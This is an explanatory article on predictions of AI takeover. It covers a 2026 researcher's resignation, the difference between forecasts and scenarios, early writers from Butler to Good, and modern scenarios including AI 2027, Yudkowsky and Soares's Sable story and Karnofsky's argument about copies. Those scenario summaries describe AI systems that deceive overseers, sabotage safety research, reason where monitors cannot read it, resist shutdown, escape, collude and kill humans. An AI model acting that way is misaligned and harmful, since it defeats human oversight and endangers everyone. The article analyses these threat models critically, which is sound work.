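# Popular predictions of AI takeover: what they say and whether uncertain scenarios justify concern

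## What is an AI takeover, and what kinds of writing predict one?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain effectively all power over the world against people's wishes, and people cannot take it back. Playwrights, novelists and film-makers have told such stories for about a century. Since the 2010s, philosophers, computer scientists and the heads of AI companies have also discussed a takeover as a real possibility. They disagree about how likely it is, how it would come about and what would happen to people afterwards, and some think the whole subject is a distraction.

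In September 2026 the argument reached people who had never followed it. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had worked there for four months, after a longer period at its rival OpenAI. He wrote on the social network X that the people building AI earnestly believe that it "could kill us all by ...". *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026), a commentary for the magazine Fortune, reported that his post had over 150 million views after two days. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) included replies from two colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the problem of making AI systems keep to human intentions), agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel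 Marks, who leads its work on supervising very capable systems, wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years.

Reporters then asked how this would happen. The Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline pointed out that Hubinger had not explained it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) answered in general terms that people might use a very powerful AI as a weapon, or might lose control of one that copies itself, evades its overseers and resists shutdown. Forlini complained that Coxon's post was vague and offered neither proof nor an example a regulator could act on.

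Much of Coxon's post is testimony that his colleagues hold this fear, which others can check and which Hubinger and Marks promptly confirmed. Whether the fear is sound is a separate question. Critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours them. Coxon's own finances fit that suspicion poorly. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still held OpenAI shares in November, when he told AFP that he would give the proceeds to AI safety organisations (*"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés*, 2026). He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but feared what competition would lead it to do later. His warning therefore rests on an argument about future systems, and understanding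 that argument requires some vocabulary.

### Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues aims its developers did not intend and would reject. A chatbot that flatters its users because flattery earned good ratings in training is misaligned, but it poses no threat of takeover. The worry is about a misaligned superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. No such system exists. Hubinger called the risk from present models low, and Coxon told CNN, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, that current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to the point of extinction. Both men are alarmed that AI systems may soon help to build better AI systems, and that nobody yet has a plan for aligning the resulting systems.

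Powerful AI could change the world a great deal without taking over. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' statements into three camps. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first state or company with superintelligence to overpower all its rivals while keeping the system under its own control. That may be dreadful, but humans would still be in charge. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect machines to do most jobs while humans carry on as owners and consumers. Only the "extinction doctrine" involves a takeover in the sense used here, in which humanity loses control of superintelligence and ends up extinct or permanently disempowered.

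Disempowerment means that humanity loses control of its future, whether or not anyone dies. Amadori and colleagues describe a sudden route, in which a single system acts cooperatively until it can seize power, and a slow one, in which people gradually hand over economic, political and social functions. The slow route is harder to call a takeover, because people may agree to every step. It still counts as one if they object to the result and can no longer reverse it.

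A takeover could lead to extinction, the death of every human, but the two are different. In a statement in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and then "most people could die". He expects the loss of control but treats the deaths as a possibility, and he writes of most people rather than all. Extinction could also, in principle, happen without an AI takeover, if a human group used AI to make a weapon.

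Existential catastrophe is the broadest of these terms. It covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved, so a takeover that left everybody alive under the permanent supervision of machines would very probably qualify. Journalists and researchers often say "doom" instead, and write p(doom) for its probability. Axios found that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has given 10% to 20% for extinction, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 25% for things going "really, really badly". These estimates cover different outcomes, so comparing them does not show which of the two is more pessimistic.

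### Instrumental goals

Most of the reasoning behind takeover predictions relies on instrumental goals, which are things worth seeking because they help with almost any other aim. A system whose only aim is to prove as many theorems as possible could prove more with more computers, and money buys computers. It would prove no further theorems if its operators switched it off, so it would favor plans in which it stays on. The same intermediate steps would help a system whose aim was to predict the weather or make paperclips (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example). This reasoning doesn't require the system to have malice or any other feeling. People matter to its plans because they own resources and can switch it off.

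This works only under certain conditions. The system has to plan ahead and understand that people can switch it off. Its aim has to be open-ended enough that extra resources remain useful. A machine that only has to make one cup of coffee gains little from a second power station. A grab for power also needs some chance of success, since a failed attempt would bring about the shutdown the system had reason to avoid. A weak misaligned system may therefore behave in much the same way as a well-aligned one.

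The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that natural selection gave humans their appetite for dominance and that a designed machine need not share it. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, sees no reason why anyone would build a drive for self-preservation into a robot. These are good replies to the idea that intelligence brings ambition, but they are weaker against the theorem-prover, which has no drive to survive and stays on so that it can prove theorems. Pinker and LeCun would have a stronger case if they disputed the conditions, arguing that developers will not build systems with such open-ended aims or will notice in time if they do.

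### Prophecy, forecast, scenario and fiction

Claims about AI takeover appear in at least four kinds of writing, each with different obligations for its author.

A prophecy is a statement that something will happen, with no probability and no way to check it along the way. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* quotes one from Coxon's thread: "These will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything". He is certain about the event, but "soon" sets no deadline, so a critic can never point to a date by which it should have happened. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same form, with a condition attached. Prophecies can also be reassuring. The writer Gregory Stock, whose book is the subject of Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, holds that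 a future superintelligence would have no need to get rid of humanity because humans are so useful to it. A prophecy may be true, and its author may have excellent reasons for it, but a reader can't tell from the statement alone.

In his most famous line, Coxon says that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gives a date but claims only that this is possible. "Could" is compatible with a chance of one in two or one in a million, so humanity's survival to 2030 would not prove him wrong.

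A forecast states how likely an event is by a given date, and somebody can later score it. Hubinger's reply about human extinction comes close to one: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Someone who thinks the chance of extinction by 2036 is 1% can tell that they disagree with him, and roughly by how much. Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* noted that the figure is his personal view, not Anthropic's. Because the figure is a lower bound, which both 11% and 90% satisfy, a scorer would have to ask him for a single number.

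Forecasts of human extinction are also difficult to score fairly. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose Hubinger had said exactly 10%. If humanity survives to 2036, his score is (0.1 − 0)², or 0.01, while a person who said 0% gets a perfect 0. If humanity dies out, his score is (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, which is better than the other person's 1, but nobody is left to record it. The lowest forecast therefore gets the best score whenever anyone is alive to do the scoring, whether or not it was the most reasonable forecast in 2026. Forecasts of earlier steps, such as the year in which AI systems can do all of a programmer's work, do not have this problem.

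Some critics oppose putting any number on the risk. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that a probability implies expertise nobody has, because no one has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one. He thinks the public hears "10%" from a person with Hubinger's title and takes it for an expert estimate. Hinton conceded much of this when he told CNN that his own figure was a wild guess. Axios observed that inside an AI company 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas passengers who heard that figure from an aircraft maker would refuse to board. Gold is right about how such numbers sound, but his advice would leave the public with "could" and "soon", which sound just as alarming and are harder to contradict.

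A scenario is a sequence of events described as possible, but not necessarily likely. *Introducing AI 2027*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, includes the line "Humanity starts colonizing space at the very end of the 2020s." This sounds bolder than anything Coxon wrote, but the summary's writer, who co-wrote the scenario, immediately qualifies it. He describes the scenario as being at the 80th percentile for speed, which leaves about four chances in five that things move more slowly. He and his co-authors claim that each step could lead to the next, and they do not feel safe ruling out the whole scenario. Reaching 2030 without space colonies would not refute them. A critic would have to find a step that could not happen, or show that the whole scenario is too improbable to deserve attention.

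Fiction writers don't assert anything about what will happen. The narrator of *Turn left to Eden*, a short story on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalls humanity's end with the words "In those last moments as we faded out". Nobody could say this in earnest, because if it were true, no one would be left to say it. Some storytellers do attach a claim to the story, though. Gwern Branwen labelled *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* as fictional and introduced it as something to "stretch your imagination", but he also claimed that its plot uses only effects already known from machine learning research. Readers can check that claim against the research literature even though the plot is invented. Clymer (2025) also tells a story in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, about an AI called U3 that hides its misaligned goals by appearing cooperative, but he uses the word "might"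 to present it as a scenario. Readers can't tell from the prose which of the two is fiction, so they have to look at what each author says about the story.

Readers often mistake a scenario for a forecast. After the group behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, published new estimates, the magazine Inc ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". The group replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that it had never been confident of any particular year. It also said that several newspapers had overstated how far lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast had moved, because they compared his old mode with his new median. His old mode, the single year he thought most likely for the arrival of AI that can match human experts, was 2027. His old median, the date by which he gave it an even chance, was 2028. By January 2026 his median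 had moved to December 2030, and his colleague Eli Lifland's had moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. The group updated its estimates again in April 2026. The group is partly to blame for the confusion. It put a year in the title, kept that title after Kokotajlo's median had moved later, partly because changing it would have been annoying, and admits that it did not display its medians prominently.

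Recognizing what kind of writing each text is would resolve a good part of the quarrel of September 2026. The hardest part would remain, because only a takeover could confirm a prediction of one, and by then the confirmation would be useless to the people who had asked for it. Axios's editors called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but also urged members of Congress to take note of them. That combination is strange but may be defensible, depending on what such texts imply for people who have to make decisions before any of the predictions can be confirmed.

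## How did earlier writers imagine machines ruling humanity?

People predicted that machines would rule humanity long before the electronic computer. One of the earliest was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman in New Zealand who had just read Darwin's *Origin of Species*. The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines" on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym Cellarius. The letter is now in *Canterbury Pieces*, a collection of his early journalism.

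Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life alongside plants and animals. He argued that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. People keep and improve the machines that serve them well, and the rest die out, as clocks might if everyone came to use watches. Machines were improving much faster than animals ever had, so he concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He imagined these successors as free of ambition, greed and jealousy, with no wish to rule. They would surpass humans only because people kept improving them. Humans would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He expected the machines to be kind masters because they would need people to fuel, repair and build them. That kindness might end if machines ever learned to reproduce by themselves, but he thought this was a very remote possibility.

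Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine at once. If people found that impossible, he added, their servitude had already begun. How much of this he meant is hard to tell. He also claimed that meat-eating had added far more to the happiness of farm animals than it had taken away, which reads like a joke. In 1865 he wrote to the same newspaper to correct "a previous correspondent", who was himself, and argued that machines are extra limbs of the human body, not rivals to it. The 1863 letter is a prophecy in the sense used earlier, because Butler called the machines' supremacy simply a question of time and gave no date.

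Butler returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), with a gloomier account. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a history of ideas about evolving machines, describes how he now focused on market economics. People profit from machines that make other machines, so they spend ever more labour on improving them, even if the machines live off people like parasites. Butler also feared that machines would make strong and weak people equally capable, so that natural selection would stop favouring strength and human bodies would waste away. The people of Erewhon find the argument convincing enough to outlaw their more recent machinery.

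### Themes more than a century old

Butler had already written about evolving machines displacing people, making them servants, and weakening them by looking after them. Other writers soon took up the same themes. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described a learning machine made of wheels and bands to a Cambridge debating club. He suggested that it might build slightly varied copies of itself, and that natural selection would favor those best at finding fuel. In 1879 George Eliot wrote about self-reproducing machines, mass unemployment and human decline. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people have grown feeble in the care of a worldwide machine, and disaster follows when it breaks down.

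Taylor and Dorin found that most of the writers they surveyed thought the evolution of ever more intelligent machines was inevitable. Butler, and later the scientist J. D. Bernal, thought that people could probably prevent it only by giving up technology altogether. Among the surveyed writers, only Karel Čapek seriously considered whether people might control how the machines reproduce. Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English, and they suspect that the works lean towards dystopia because young white men wrote most of them. Their survey can show that a theme is old, but it doesn't measure how common the fear was.

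Čapek's play *R.U.R.* brought the word "robot" into English. According to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, he wrote it in 1920, and it opened in Prague in early 1921 and reached New York the next year. His robots are artificial people of flesh and bone, sold by a factory as workers and soldiers. By the time they revolt, they outnumber humans by at least a thousand to one, and they seize the weapons, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships. In *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, Čapek gives them a human desire for power. A robot named Radius, whose maker gave him a better brain than the others, refuses to work and announces, "I want to be master over people." The robots' leaflet orders them to kill every man and woman but to spare the factories and go back to work afterwards. They leave one man alive, a builder, because he works with his hands as they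 do.

Even before the revolt in the play, women have stopped having children. The universities petition for fewer robots, but the shareholders refuse, governments want bigger armies, and manufacturers keep ordering more. No one dares to propose stopping production. The factory's managers rely on a safeguard much like Butler's. Only they hold the formula for making robots, so they expect the robots to beg for terms. But one manager's wife has just burned the formula, and the robots kill nearly everyone who might have reconstructed it. A year later, eight million robots have died and nobody can replace them. Butler had assumed that machines which depend on people would treat them well, but Čapek saw that dependence protects people only if the machines understand it and act on it in time.

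When George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton debated Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* in London, Čapek replied that he had been much more interested in men than in robots, so the play was not mainly a prediction about machines.

### Turing and Good

The mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, raised the subject in two talks in 1951. In one, he expected that machines, once they could think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. He gave the machines no motive and didn't describe the takeover. All he said about the people was that intellectuals afraid for their jobs would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. In the other talk, he allowed that people might keep the machines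 subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought humanity would still feel greatly humbled. If this happened at all, he thought, it would almost certainly be within the next thousand years. Some scholars read these passages as light comedy, others as satire aimed at intellectuals who thought their own position safe.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, supplied a mechanism that Turing had only hinted at. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* dates his paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", to 1965, though some catalogues list it under the following year. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The argument is short:

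1. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than itself.
3. Those machines could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first two steps follow from the definition. The third also assumes that each improvement makes the next one easy enough for progress to continue. If every gain took ten times as much effort as the last, the machine could keep improving without an intelligence explosion. John W. Campbell had used the loop before Good, in a 1932 magazine story in which machines save the Earth from invaders by designing a series of ever better successors, though humanity does not survive. As late as 2018, Taylor and Dorin knew of no serious scientific work on machines that design themselves. By 2026, such machines were among Hubinger and Coxon's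 main worries.

Good's paper is mostly hopeful. He held that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he thought people would never have to invent anything else after it, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition covers most of what researchers now call the alignment problem. It is easy to leave out when quoting Good, as organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* does by ending the sentence just before it. Good later became less hopeful. In *Our Final Invention* (2013), the writer James Barrat reports that by 1998 Good suspected the word "survival" in his opening claim should be "extinction".

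### Predictions with dates, 1988 to 2000

From the late 1980s several technologists published takeover predictions as non-fiction and attached dates to them.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent robots would outcompete people economically and eventually replace them. They could do this by performing better at lower cost, without any hostility. Moravec welcomed the prospect because he saw the robots as humanity's children. He estimated that matching a human brain would take ten trillion calculations per second, and he expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and $1,000 personal computers by 2030. Both milestones came early, if one counts the graphics cards that home users could buy by the late 2010s. But the first supercomputers to reach that speed were no more intelligent than their predecessors, and Moravec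 later raised his estimate of the computing power needed tenfold.

His timetable for robots was less accurate than his forecast of hardware speed, which was about right. In *Robot* (1999) he expected general-purpose robots with roughly the abilities of a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040. No such household robot was on sale in 2010. He also got the order of the abilities wrong, since by 2020 computers were writing passable essays while robots still struggled with laundry. Yet Moravec had pointed out in 1988 that tests of adult reasoning are easier for computers than the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

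Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, was more alarmed. In *March of the Machines* (1997) he argued that commercial pressure would drive automation and that arms races would push armies to give their machines more autonomy. He thought the machines need not want power at the outset, because any that changed themselves toward a will to survive would be the hardest to switch off. He expected humanity to become "merely an insignificant historical dot". The book's cover text claimed that robots already had the brain power of insects, would have that of cats within five years and would be more intelligent than humans in ten to fifty. The prediction about cats had failed by 2002. The prediction about humans covers 2007 to 2047, a range too wide to be of much use as a forecast.

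Another reviewer, John Durant, objected in the New Statesman to Warwick's suggestion that the chess computer Deep Blue had let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match after showing him who was the better player. A program that searches for good chess moves has no such intention, and Warwick's mistake gives readers reason to question his claims about other machines. Two Russian reviewers, Medvedev and Aldasheva, argued that people could use other machines to fight any that rebelled. That is a reasonable response to a single faulty robot, but it helps much less if the other machines have the same fault.

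Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to a wide audience with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an April 2000 essay in Wired. He grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three might produce things that copy themselves, so that one accident or attack could spread without limit. Drawing on Moravec, he feared that superior robots would crowd out humans as superior species have crowded out others. He also quoted a passage about people becoming so dependent on machines that they could no longer turn them off, then revealed that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Joy condemned Kaczynski's crimes but thought his reasoning deserved an answer. He proposed giving up the most dangerous research, a narrower version of Butler's war on machines.

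Joy thought it quite likely that the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, tiny machines that build things atom by atom, would come by 2020, but it did not. He also expected that by 2030, now four years away, people could mass-produce computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000.

These writers predicted hardware far more accurately than they predicted what machines would do with it. Their missed dates are good reason to distrust their timetables, but weaker evidence about whether a takeover will ever happen, because a writer can correctly predict an event and get its date wrong.

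### How film plots differ from researchers' scenarios

Far more people know the idea from two film series. In *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, an American defence network called Skynet becomes self-aware, treats all humans as a threat and starts a nuclear war. Its robots, some of which look human, then hunt the survivors for decades, until a human resistance defeats Skynet in 2029. The 1991 sequel dates the nuclear attack to 29 August 1997, but the film-makers did not intend this as a forecast. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines have won a war in which people darkened the sky to cut off their solar power. They now keep humans in pods as a source of energy, with a simulated world to occupy their minds. This would not work, because a resting human body gives off about 100 watts of heat, all of it from food, and the machines would get more energy by burning the food.

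In researchers' scenarios, the machines usually don't hate people. The physicist Stephen Hawking argued that the real danger from AI is competence rather than malice, and compared humanity to an anthill on land that an engineer wants to flood for a hydroelectric scheme. Machines in films sometimes have motives other than hatred too. Skynet attacks when its frightened operators try to switch it off, and staying switched on is the kind of instrumental goal that researchers worry about. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), two defence computers take over the world to prevent war, which is the task their builders gave them. But the films also make the machines cruel and have them care what people think of them.

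The long war in fiction is a bigger departure from what researchers expect. An AI system able to plan would have reason to wait until it expected to win, so researchers tend to imagine an attempt that either fails early or succeeds quickly. Neither outcome gives a film much of a plot. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the preference for scenarios that make a good plot "good story bias", and it favours evenly matched opponents and a human victory. However, the researchers' version assumes that the AI is far ahead of everyone who might stop it. If its lead were small, a long struggle would be plausible. A gradual loss of control, of the kind described earlier, would involve no battle.

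Films use humanoid robots mostly for visual effect. In many recent scenarios, the system is software running in data centres, and it acts through computer networks, money and the people it persuades or pays. Machines in films often turn murderous when they become self-aware, while researchers ask what a system can do and what goals it has. Consciousness would not necessarily make a system dangerous, and a system could be dangerous without it.

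### Is the idea false because it is science fiction?

Critics often dismiss takeover warnings by mentioning *The Terminator*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has rightly complained that such films misrepresent how AI systems are built. He has also become one of the best-known scientists warning that people could lose control of AI. These positions are consistent because the argument from instrumental goals doesn't depend on AI resembling Skynet, the system in the films.

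Novelists choose events because they make good stories, whether or not they could happen. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in 1914, three decades before anyone built one, but he also sent a man into the distant future on a time machine. Both are science fiction, so readers can judge which is possible only by examining how each would work. The same test would rule out the human batteries of *The Matrix* fairly quickly. Watching an event many times in films may also make it feel more likely than it is, so a fear that comes only from films deserves less weight.

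The age of Butler's 1863 warning does not show that the danger is real, although that inference is popular. IFLScience reported that his letter had circulated on social media again after Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy shared it. Butler was looking at steam engines and watches, had no evidence about software, and argued the reverse two years later. The many later versions are not independent evidence either, since Forster acknowledged Butler's influence, Turing cited him by name, and Joy relied on Moravec. The idea could have lasted 160 years because it makes a good story about masters and servants, even if it is false.

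This long history counts against one suspicion about the warnings of 2026, that AI companies made up the danger to raise their valuations. The companies may exaggerate it, but Butler wrote about it long before they existed.

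## How do today's takeover scenarios unfold?

Samuel Butler predicted that machines would rule but said little about how that would happen. Since 2019, several researchers have tried to describe the steps. In the best-known scenarios, one AI system becomes far more capable than people and outmanoeuvres them within a few years. In others, AI systems of ordinary human ability take over because there are so many of them, or people gradually hand the running of society to AI until they can't take it back. Each scenario depends on one assumption more than any other, and a reader who rejects that assumption has good reason to reject the scenario.

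### The "race" ending of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, invented an American company called OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind it. They wrote two endings that branch from a single decision. The "race" ending, in which AI takes over, goes like this:

1. OpenBrain builds AI systems mainly to speed up its own AI research. By March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which writes code better than any human. China has stolen the previous model, so neither country wants to slow down.
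2. Training rewards work that looks good to the company, because on most subjects nobody can tell an honest answer from one that only seems honest. By September 2027 the next model, Agent-4, surpasses every human at AI research. Its aims are to keep doing research, to gain influence and to avoid shutdown, and it gives human preferences almost no weight.
3. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their safety work. The evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model.
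4. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. Agent-5 gives politicians and generals excellent advice, and they trust it with more and more decisions.
5. In 2028 the American and Chinese AI systems each persuade their own side to build weapons and robot factories at great speed. In 2029 the two systems negotiate what looks like a peace treaty. Under it, a joint successor called Consensus-1 replaces them both, and it inherits their aims.
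6. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 finds the remaining humans in the way of its factories and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. Drones kill the survivors. It keeps scans of their brains, and later its world includes human-like creatures engineered to approve of its work.

AI 2027 names December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future, about two and a half years before AI kills them. Hardly anyone notices this loss of control at the time. Most diseases become curable, poverty ends, and people who had warned about AI are mocked because none of the disasters they predicted has happened.

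The pace of AI 2027 depends on its "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June and about 50 in September. The 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up thirtyfold, but they only quadruple the rate of progress because research also needs experiments, which still have to wait for computer time.

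The rest of the plot depends heavily on this acceleration. AI 2027's median guess is that AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at every task within a year, but it considers a pace up to five times faster or slower plausible. If the change took five years, the committee in step 3 would have years, not weeks, to find out whether Agent-4 was sabotaging its work, although OpenBrain would still have a competitor close behind. AI 2027 is also more hopeful about a world where models keep reasoning in mostly faithful English, because people would find misalignment much easier to spot. In the scenario, OpenBrain lets its models reason in long lists of numbers from early 2027 because this is more efficient.

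AI 2027 says its plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, which is less persuasive power than critics sometimes think the scenario requires. This seems to understate the skill needed, since Agent-5 ends up running the armed forces of two countries and typical lobbyists never gain that kind of power. In the story, Agent-5 gains authority mostly because its advice is good and because each government fears that the other will follow such advice first.

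*AI 2027* says in its opening, "Our goal is predictive accuracy," and describes its scenario as one of many possible futures. In a footnote, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors call the scenario roughly their mode, the single most likely path. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. He added that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that this median had moved later by the time they published.

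AI 2027 presents some parts of its scenario with more confidence than others. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends existing trends in computing power and test scores. By late 2027, it is guessing at the strategy of AI systems smarter than the forecasters, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The race ending came first and follows what seemed most plausible at each point. The "slowdown" ending came later and describes what seemed the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. AI 2027 recommends neither ending as a plan.

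### The story of Sable

The middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, is a story about an AI called Sable. SuperSummary's study guide to the book retells the story chapter by chapter.

A company called Galvanic finishes training an AI called Sable and sets it to work overnight on famous mathematical problems, using 200,000 specialised AI chips. Sable has a lasting memory, performs better with more chips, and reasons in numbers instead of words. Within hours its thinking has changed so much that the company's monitoring no longer recognises thoughts of escape. Sable also influences its next round of training so that later copies will share its plans. Galvanic notices only that the mathematics went well and starts selling Sable to other businesses.

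The copies begin to cooperate in secret, and one of them ends up running unsupervised. Over the following months, Sable collects money and human helpers, some of whom don't know who they work for, and sabotages competing AI projects. Then it causes a pandemic, but it doesn't try to kill everyone at once because it still needs people to run the power stations and chip factories. Patients depend on Sable to design their treatments, and robots replace the workers who die. After six months, a tenth of humanity is dead and nobody resists automation any more.

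Sable becomes a superintelligence only after all this, three years after it leaves the laboratory. Until then it has an alignment problem of its own, because more training might change its goals and it isn't clever enough to redesign itself by hand. Once it fully understands its own workings, it improves itself repeatedly and builds molecular machines that copy themselves. The last people die either because it kills them or because its industry makes the Earth uninhabitable.

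In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives before the robot factories, whereas Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, defeats most of humanity before it becomes superintelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on their book's website, that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible version. They also consider it entirely plausible that Sable could have gone almost directly from the overnight run to superintelligence.

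The story depends on the claim that a sufficiently capable misaligned AI would win however people tried to stop it. *Why did you pick this setup?* describes Sable's path as an arbitrary choice among many that lead to the same place. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* argues that even an enormous effort to secure the internet and the world's DNA laboratories would almost surely fail because a superintelligence would find another route, and that the only realistic time to stop one is before anybody builds it.

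*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares superhuman AI to Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat. When both sides start with the same pieces, anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even without being able to predict its moves. But even an average player can beat Stockfish with enough extra pieces, and Sable, the AI in the book's story, starts with no money, body or legal rights in a world where people own everything. Nobody knows how big a disadvantage superior intelligence can overcome, and chess can't settle the question. The story partly addresses this by having customers pay to run Sable on their own networks, which gives it much of what it lacks.

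Sable also has no rival of similar ability. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website defends this partly on grounds of realism. A second AI as capable as Sable might expose it, but the two might also make a deal, as the Chinese system and Agent-5 do in *AI 2027*.

Some of Sable's abilities go beyond those of existing models. AI in Context made a 40-minute video version and published a list of its changes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and their retelling. It notes that the most powerful models of the time did not reason in raw numbers or work as one mind across hundreds of thousands of chips. The Sable in the video reasons in text and runs as many separate copies, like a larger version of a current model. AI in Context concluded that a dangerous situation might not require any major breakthrough in design. Rewriting a story can't prove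 that, but it does mean critics must do more than point to Sable's unusual memory or way of thinking.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II* that their scenario "isn't a prediction". According to SuperSummary, they make an exception for the ending, in which humanity has no chance against superintelligence if companies and countries keep racing to build it. They base their case on the arguments in the first part of the book and invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story that ends well. In their experience, such stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. The challenge is fair, but they judge what is realistic by the book's own arguments, so it will not persuade readers who reject those arguments.

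*AI 2027* and the Sable story both include reasoning that people can't read, secret sabotage, an engineered disease and robots that replace workers. The two scenarios are not independent predictions, because their writers have ties to the same institute. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, used to do research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky, who wrote the Sable story with Soares, co-founded the institute. Soares is its president, according to Astral Codex Ten's review of their book.

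### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued on his blog Cold Takes in 2022 that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it afterwards. Whoever trains the first system that can do any job a person can do from a computer will therefore have enough computing power to run a great many copies. The number that could run for a year is

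copies = training computation ÷ (computation per second for one copy × seconds in a year).

Karnofsky measured computation in FLOP, meaning single additions or multiplications. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ FLOP and that each copy would use 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computation used for training could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. He put this at 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, which he took to be about 5 billion. The copies would outnumber the active and reserve members of the US armed forces by more than a hundred to one. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so 300 million copies working at human speed around the clock would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion employees.

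Karnofsky describes the next steps less exactly. The copies earn money to buy more hardware, and they find ways to run more copies on the hardware they have. Companies and armies put them to work everywhere. If the copies shared an aim hostile to people, most of them would behave well until they could win by acting together, much as people living under a hated government avoid isolated, doomed revolts. They would need a site where nobody could switch them off, and he thinks they could get one with help from people they had paid, deceived or threatened. From there they could build enough military strength to overpower everyone else.

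#### Which of his inputs have changed?

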